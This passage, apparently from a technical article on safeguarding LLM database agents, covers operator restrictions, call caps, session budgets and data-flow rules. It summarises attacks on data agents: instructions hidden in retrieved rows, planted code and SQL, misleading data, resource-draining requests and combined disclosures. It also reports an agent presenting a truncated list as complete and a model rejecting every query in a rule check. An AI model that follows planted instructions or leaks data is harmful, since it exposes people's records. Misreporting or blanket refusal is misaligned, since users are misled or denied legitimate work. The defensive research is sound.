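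Aggregates are more common in business reporting. *Workload Insights From The Snowflake Data Cloud* (Szlang, Bress and colleagues, 2025) examined 667 million statements that reporting and dashboard programs sent to Snowflake, a database hosting company, during one week of October 2024. Among the SELECT queries, 55% used GROUP BY, 54% used ORDER BY and 46% used joins. A quarter used WITH, but WITH is also used to name ordinary subqueries, so this figure doesn't show how many queries were recursive.

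Many of these aggregates don't create new values. The most common, at 58% of all uses, was ANY_VALUE, which returns an arbitrary value from each group. Reporting programs use it to add descriptive columns, such as a customer's name next to the customer's number. MAX and MIN made up another 16%, and SUM and COUNT 27%. By contrast, in the workload that *Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries* (2017) describes, COUNT made up 51% of aggregate uses and SUM 29%. About a third of the queries in that workload returned only aggregates.

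None of these figures measures the share of queries that fit the six operators, because a query without an aggregate may still sort its rows, do arithmetic or search inside text. Sorting is the easiest to replace, since the tool can sort the rows after the classical query finishes.

### A small number of templates covers most queries

Fixed queries could restore the missing features, but whether they are practical depends on how varied people's questions are. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (Li, Mimno and Jo, 2026) examines this variety using 20,489 pairs of questions and SQL queries for 376 databases. Most pairs came from existing benchmarks, including 11,245 from Spider and 6,601 from BIRD. The researchers created another 2,112 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 88 published database designs and checked them by hand.

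They then reduced each query to a template by replacing table names, column names and constants with placeholders. For example, `SELECT name FROM employees WHERE salary > 50000` becomes `SELECT variable FROM variable WHERE variable > num`. This produced 4,587 templates:

| Share of queries covered | Templates needed | Share of all templates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.15% |
| 30% | 42 | 0.92% |
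| 50% | 140 | 3.05% |
| 70% | 605 | 13.19% |
| 90% | 2,565 | 55.92% |

The study's introduction credits the top 13% of templates with 90% of queries, but its own counts and abstract give 70%.

Queries also didn't get steadily more complex as databases gained tables. The median query used two tables, one join and no aggregate or grouping. One of the two most common templates looks up rows by a text value, which selection and projection can do. The other is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM variable`, which the six operators can't express.

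The 605 templates would not answer 70% of questions by themselves, because someone still has to choose the tables and columns for each one, which is often the hard part. In addition, 2,341 queries (11%) had a template that no other query shared. By a standard statistical estimate, the next question from the same mix would therefore have about an 11% chance of needing a new template.

Abedini (2026) warns in *A Demonstration of SQLyzr* that benchmark queries often don't reflect real use of SQL, so this mix may not resemble what users ask. For a bank's actual workload of reports and analyses, *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) estimates that more than half of the queries would match the template of an earlier one.

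### Arithmetic on fetched rows

An agent without SUM can fetch the rows and add up the values itself. Laravel, which makes software for building web applications, describes a customer-support agent that did this when a customer asked how much they had spent in three months. The agent fetched the customer's invoices for that period and added up the amounts in its reply.

This is reasonable for a few invoices, as long as the agent also fetches the invoice numbers, because set semantics would otherwise merge equal amounts. The agent also needs every row, so a cap of 50 rows would make the total of 80 invoices too low.

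For longer lists, the agent can pass the rows to a program, which adds them exactly and keeps them out of the model's context. The program needs its own time and memory limits, but a runaway program outside the database doesn't slow down other people's queries.

### Following a chain by repeated calls

An agent can replace recursion by sending one query for each step. Suppose a company is a single chain of 26 people, in which person 1 manages person 2, person 2 manages person 3, and so on. A user asks for everyone under person 1, and the tool allows 20 calls per task.

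The first call selects the rows of Manages where boss is 1 and returns person 2. The second call does the same for person 2 and returns person 3. The 20th call returns person 21, and then the agent has to stop. It has found 20 of the 25 people, and every query ran without an error. If it presents the list as everyone under person 1, the user can't tell that five people are missing.

The agent has some evidence that its answer is incomplete, because its last call still returned someone. Only an empty result shows that a chain has ended, so a complete answer takes 26 calls. When the tool rejects the 21st call, its error message should include an instruction to describe the answer as incomplete.

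The agent can avoid the problem by following several links in each query. A query for the next five levels uses five copies of Manages and can label each level with a constant. The agent can then tell from an empty level that the chain has ended.

| Levels per query | Calls for a complete answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 26 | 1 |

The agent doesn't need to know the depth in advance. If the last level of a 26-level query isn't empty, the agent can start another query from that level. Longer queries also help when each manager has many workers, because the intermediate ids stay inside the database. With one level per call, the agent has to read every id at one level and write it into the next query, which is impractical for 5,000 people and impossible if the tool returns only 50 rows.

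If the data may contain a cycle, the agent also has to remember which people it has already found. Otherwise it could keep going around the cycle until it runs out of calls.

Very long chains need a recursive query. DuckDB (2026) tested one on a chain of 20,000 nodes, and a preview of the database's next version finished in 0.095 seconds. An agent that followed one link per call would need about 20,000 calls, which would take more than five hours at one call per second.

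### Narrow tools or general read access?

Laravel's developers tried both designs for their support agent. They began with narrow tools, each running one prewritten query. The application supplied the customer's id, so no text in a prompt could make a tool return another customer's data. The developers could test each query separately and use any joins or aggregates they needed.

Problems began with about a dozen tools. Their descriptions filled much of the model's context, and the model sometimes chose the wrong tool, such as the invoice tool for a question about a subscription. The agent also failed on reasonable questions because nobody had written a tool for them. The developers then built a single tool that accepts a table, columns and filters, and checks them against lists of what the agent may use. It handled most support questions, which involved five tables, but joins and aggregates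 are hard to express in it.

Laravel still recommends narrow tools for questions that developers can predict, calling them the safest and most predictable choice. Li and colleagues argue that templates could be safer, cheaper and easier to audit than SQL written by a model. But their figures also support general access, because about one query in nine had a template that no other query shared.

The six operators are a compromise between these designs. They let an agent combine tables in unplanned ways, but they exclude the simple counts and totals that a narrow tool can easily provide. A developer could give the agent the six operators for unexpected lookups and a few fixed queries for common totals. Laravel suggests logging the agent's queries and writing a dedicated tool when the same pattern keeps appearing.

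Such logs can mislead because they contain only the queries that people could run. Marcus, Tao and colleagues, in *Survivorship Bias in Industrial Database Workloads*, describe a company that greatly sped up queries that calculate totals by year, month and day at the same time. Over the next 16 weeks, the share of customers using these queries rose from about 2% to 6%, though announcing the change may have caused some of the increase. The logs of a tool without aggregates will contain no totals, however many users want them. The operator should therefore also record the questions that the agent couldn't answer, and those for which it fetched many rows just to add them up.

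## Do the guarantees for one query extend to a whole session?

Of the three guarantees, only the one that queries leave the database unchanged extends to a whole session. The other two don't, because an agent can keep sending queries forever, even if each one finishes, and a thousand answers of 1,000 rows each add up to a million rows. The agent's loop brings back the problem that recursion causes in SQL, since each pass finishes but the six operators don't limit the number of passes.

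### A capped loop ends if its calls end

A cap on the number of passes restores the guarantee that the session finishes. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) defines a small formal language for describing agents, in which every loop has a counter n. On each pass, the agent calls the model and a tool, and may then restart the loop with n − 1. At n = 0, the loop returns whatever it has. Liu proves that the loop ends after at most n passes if every model and tool call ends.

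The proof is by induction on n. If n is 0, the loop stops at once. Otherwise, the first pass finishes because each of its calls finishes, and it restarts the loop at most once. The restarted loop takes at most n − 1 passes, so the total is at most n.

Classical queries meet the condition for the tool, and a limit on the length of the model's output meets it for the model. The program that runs the agent has to enforce the cap, since a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Of 835 agent configurations that Liu collected from GitHub, 88 had neither a tool for ending the task nor any other stopping mechanism.

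The proof depends on each pass restarting the loop at most once. If a pass could instead hand work to two sub-agents, each with a cap of n − 1, the number of passes could reach 2^n − 1, which is more than a million for n = 20. An agent and all its sub-agents should therefore share one cap.

Liu also derives a cost limit of n times the price of the most expensive call. But each pass contains two calls, one to the model and one to a tool, so the factor should be 2n, as it is in the paper's own tests. In one test, an agent capped at 20 passes made 15 of a possible 40 calls.

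### How large can a capped session get?

Suppose a tool allows 50 calls per session and 1,000 rows per answer, and no row exceeds 100 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). The answers then contain at most 50 × 1,000 × 100 = 5 million tokens in total. With 50 rows per answer, the maximum falls to 250,000. The tool needs to check the number of tokens per row separately, because a table can contain long texts and a join can produce very wide rows.

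The model may have to process far more than 5 million tokens. If every answer stays in its context and it processes the whole context again after each call, it processes 100,000 tokens after the first call, 200,000 after the second and 5 million after the last, or 127.5 million in total without caching.

Database time needs a separate limit, since a single classical query can run for years. With a limit of 30 seconds per query, 50 queries sent one at a time take at most 25 minutes.

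None of these limits protects confidential data. A session of 50 calls that return 1,000 rows each could copy an entire table of 50,000 customers.

The cap also has to count queries instead of the model's turns. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent up to 100 tool calls in a single turn, and GPT-5.5 usually wrote one large Python program that inspected the tables, queried them and combined the results. A counter in the agent's loop can miss most of these queries, but one in the query tool or the database counts them all.

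### How many queries does an agent need?

Ma and colleagues gave three agents 104 questions, each of which required data from at least two databases. The agents answered every question five times:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average database queries per question | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| Average on the question that needed most | 38.5 | 14.0 | 33.4 |
| Share of tool calls that were exploratory | 39% | 51% | 22% |

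Exploratory calls look up table structures or fetch a few sample rows. When the researchers removed the database descriptions, the agents made three to nine more tool calls per question. Good table descriptions can therefore reduce the load on a tool.

An earlier study, *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), classified the queries by purpose. OpenAI's o3 model attempted 22 tasks twice each and sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. On average, only 1.26 of these were meant to answer the whole task. The rest mostly explored tables and columns or tested part of the query. Hints about where to find the relevant information lowered the average total to 10.38 queries per attempt.

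A cap of 20 would therefore stop some agents partway through the hardest questions. A cap of 50 leaves room for them, although these figures are averages and individual runs can be longer. An agent without aggregates may also need many more calls for the same question.

Much of this work is repetitive. When Liu and colleagues had a model attempt the same question 50 times, distinct pieces often made up less than 10–20% of all the query-plan pieces. Caching suits classical queries because their answers change only when the tables do.

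### Attacks on six data agents

The caps so far assume an agent that is trying to answer a question. Wang and colleagues studied attackers who try to misuse an agent. The attackers were either outsiders who supplied data or insiders who wrote prompts, and neither could change the model, the software or its rules.

The researchers defined 14 attack techniques. For each one, they used a language model to adapt five templates to five databases, which produced 25 test requests per technique and 350 in total. They ran these on four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones, from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. BigQuery's agent supports only SQL, so it received 275 requests. The researchers then reran all 350 on DB-GPT with three other models, for a total of 3,075 runs.

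Success depended on the attacker's aim:

- **Hijacking:** the agent took any unauthorized action or gave any unauthorized output.
- **Misleading:** the agent's figure was within 10% of the false one the attacker wanted.
- **Draining resources:** the request took more than five times as many tokens, or as much time, as an ordinary request on the same database.

The table shows the success rates for attacks that used costly queries, endless exploration or combined disclosures:

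| Attack | Four open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very costly query | 4–60% | 24% | 12% |
| Repeated checks of one result in two systems | 12–20% | 40% | not tested |
| Exploring many unpromising leads | 4–68% | 76% | 16% |
| Circular or repeated searches | 0–56% | 80% | 0% |
| Combined disclosure, with the user choosing each query | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Combined disclosure, with the agent planning the queries | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |

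Each rate for a single agent comes from 25 requests, so one request changes it by four percentage points. DataInterpreter has many of the lowest rates, but it often failed to connect to the database.

An attacker can make a request that sounds like ordinary analysis but leads the agent to write an enormous scan or join. LAMBDA had the longest delays. Successful attacks took an average of 46.2 times as long as a normal request, and eight ran past the 30-minute limit. One query was for the Cartesian product of two tables with 13.8 million rows each. The complete product has about 190 trillion rows, which would take six years to produce at a million rows per second. LAMBDA could not cancel a running query, so the agent was unresponsive for 30 minutes.

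**Endless exploration** requests give the agent a vague goal and no stopping point. Most of the successful ones wasted a moderate amount of resources. If success required using ten times the normal resources instead of five, the success rate for circular searches would fall from 56% to 24% on DB-GPT and from 52% to 28% on LAMBDA.

**Combined disclosures.** Each query is permitted, but the answers together reveal a secret. In the researchers' example, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. If North has only one taxpayer, subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax.

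Replacing DB-GPT's original model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Circular searches succeeded in at most 8% of tests, down from 56%, and resource-intensive queries in 8–24%, down from 32%. Combined disclosures in which the user chose the queries still succeeded in 16–32% of tests, down from 44%.

### Which of these failures would the six operators have prevented?

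Wang and colleagues didn't test a tool limited to classical queries, so the following judgements are inferences from how each attack works. These judgements assume that the agent has no tools besides the query tool. If it can also run Python or send email, restricting its queries doesn't limit those actions.

On the open-source agents, 16–68% of attempts to get planted code to run succeeded. Removing the tool that runs code prevents attacks through generated code, because planted code is then only text. The agent can also no longer use Python for its own analysis.

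In another attack, the agent copies planted SQL into its next query. This worked in up to 48% of tests on one open-source agent. A tool limited to classical relational algebra would reject every update and function call, but the planted text could still change which rows the agent reads.

Limiting the agent to relational algebra mostly prevents repeated checks between two systems. In the researchers' example, a defect rate of 37 in 1,000 comes out as 0 with SQL's integer division and 0.037 in Python. An agent told to make the results agree can keep trying without success. The restricted agent has no division among its six operators and no second system to compare.

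Limiting an agent to relational algebra does not prevent large joins, since the Cartesian product that blocked LAMBDA is a classical query. A check on the size of intermediate results would have rejected it, and a working time limit would have stopped it.

**The restriction does not prevent long query chains.** An agent can search endlessly using only classical queries. The restriction could lengthen some chains, because the agent cannot use aggregates. Only a cap on the number of calls guarantees that the search ends.

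**The restriction to relational algebra does not stop the agent from following instructions hidden in retrieved rows.** If a note in one cell tells the agent to include all customers' contact details in its report, the agent can get them with a simple projection. The restriction does limit the damage to what the agent can read and pass on.

Limiting an agent to relational algebra does not protect it from false data, because a correct query on false rows gives a false answer. The agents tested were especially vulnerable when a planted document contradicted a table. Such attacks succeeded in 80% of tests on Databricks, 84% on BigQuery and 100% on DeepAnalyze.

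**The restriction does not prevent an agent from inferring secrets from permitted answers.** A tool limited to classical relational algebra would block the tax example, because it needs SUM. But such a tool could let an agent list names with cities and salaries with cities, while rejecting any query that returns a name with a salary. If only one employee works in Bergen, the two permitted projections reveal that person's salary. The model can match the rows in its context without submitting a join that the tool could reject. Removing SUM can also increase disclosure, because a company that wants the agent to report totals then has to give it the individual rows.

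The researchers also found that query results can push a rule out of the model's context during a long session. Access rules therefore belong in a tool that checks every request or in the database's own privileges, where they still apply. Either approach works with any query language.

### Budgets for an approved task

A fixed cap sets the same limit for every session, although a quick lookup needs less access than an audit. *SessionBound* (Wu, 2026) ties each database session to a task that a person has approved. For example, a manager might approve a review of the sales department's expenses for June. The system turns the approval into a signed token that specifies which views, columns and rows the agent may use, and when its access expires.

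The token also sets two budgets. The query budget limits how many queries the agent can attempt, and the disclosure budget limits how much data it sees, which can be measured in rows, bytes or the number of different people whose data is included. The agent writes its own SQL, and the database checks every query against the token using fixed rules rather than a language model. The database records both permitted and refused queries.

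A prototype for PostgreSQL handled all 24 test scenarios as intended. In eight of them, it blocked attempts to pack many rows into a single value, as STRING_AGG does. Small queries took about 1.5 milliseconds with the prototype and less than 0.1 without it. Wu warns that the prototype's checks on SQL text are not ready for production. A tool that accepts only operator trees wouldn't need most of these checks, so the two designs could work well together.

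Budgets create a new weakness, because a misled agent can use up its budget and block legitimate work (*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026). The budget must also be large enough for the agent to be useful but small enough to offer protection. The paper proposes asking the data's owner for approval when the budget runs out, instead of refusing outright.

Long sessions can also use up a disclosure budget without any attack. *PlanTwin* (2026) tested a system that limits how much an agent's planning model can learn about each private object. Over a session of 58 tasks, the average planning score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the score for coding tasks, which used the same objects repeatedly, fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

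### Tracking what a session has already disclosed

The number of rows is a crude measure of disclosure. An agent that fetches the same ten rows twice uses twenty rows of its budget but learns only ten. A query that totals a million salaries uses one row, although the result depends on every salary.

Wu also describes FactGate, a system that records which individual facts a task has used. It counts the values in each answer and the stored values that produced them, and each fact counts toward the budget only once. Splitting a query into pages or rewording it therefore doesn't get around the budget.

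In one test, a script sent a series of 100 queries. PostgreSQL's row-level access rules, which check each query separately, allowed all 100. FactGate had a budget of about 70% of the facts the whole series would use. It answered 36 queries, refused the 37th and released nothing more.

Because of this precision, new queries took 22 to 144 times as long as in PostgreSQL alone. The budget also doesn't measure what someone can infer from the facts, and they can learn even from a refusal that a query needed more new facts than the budget allowed. Two separately approved tasks have separate budgets, so a user with both can collect twice as much.

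FactGate supports joins, unions and common aggregates, but not difference. It can list the stored rows that produced each row in a join. A row in a difference also depends on the second table having no matching row, and there is no single accepted way to record that absence.

### Rules about which data may be combined

Some secrets depend more on what data an agent combines than on how much it reads. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that lets a doctor see customer profiles and health records but forbids joining them unless the patient has consented. Ordinary access rules can't express this restriction, because the doctor is allowed to read both tables.

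Data flow control enforces such rules by rewriting each query. Suppose every released figure must draw on the receipts of at least two people. The rewritten query counts the people whose receipts contributed to each row of the answer, then removes any row with only one. In tests on five database systems, this added almost no time. The method covers a large part of SQL but not negation or recursion, so a tool with all six operators would need an extension for difference.

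Asking a language model to enforce the rules works much worse. DAPLab, the Columbia University group that developed the method, had two models check ten queries against a tax rule, which five of the queries broke. Neither model judged more than half of them correctly, and GPT-5.5 rejected every query.

A rule that covers only single queries still can't prevent disclosure through a combination of queries. If one total covers ten people and another covers nine of them, both satisfy the two-person rule, but their difference reveals the tenth person's amount. An agent could also copy receipts into an intermediate table and use that table later. DAPLab lists rules that apply across several turns as a next step.

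The system in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) takes part of that step by storing an agent's tool calls and results as database tables and checking each new call against them. In a shopping task, for example, a rule can require the agent to buy only products from the user's order history, so an advertisement in an email can't make it buy anything else. On a benchmark of such tasks, an agent with these rules completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded.

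Task success depended heavily on how the system responded after blocking a call. Ending the task at the first violation reduced success by 36.2%, and a general warning reduced it by 10.5%. A message that explained the broken rule and named suitable data sources raised it by 6.5%, compared with having no defence. A query tool that refuses a large join should therefore tell the agent which condition is missing.

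Most of these rules still apply to one call at a time, although they can depend on earlier results. Summers and colleagues leave rules for whole sequences of calls to future work. A language model wrote most of the rules used in their tests, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be missing or too strict.
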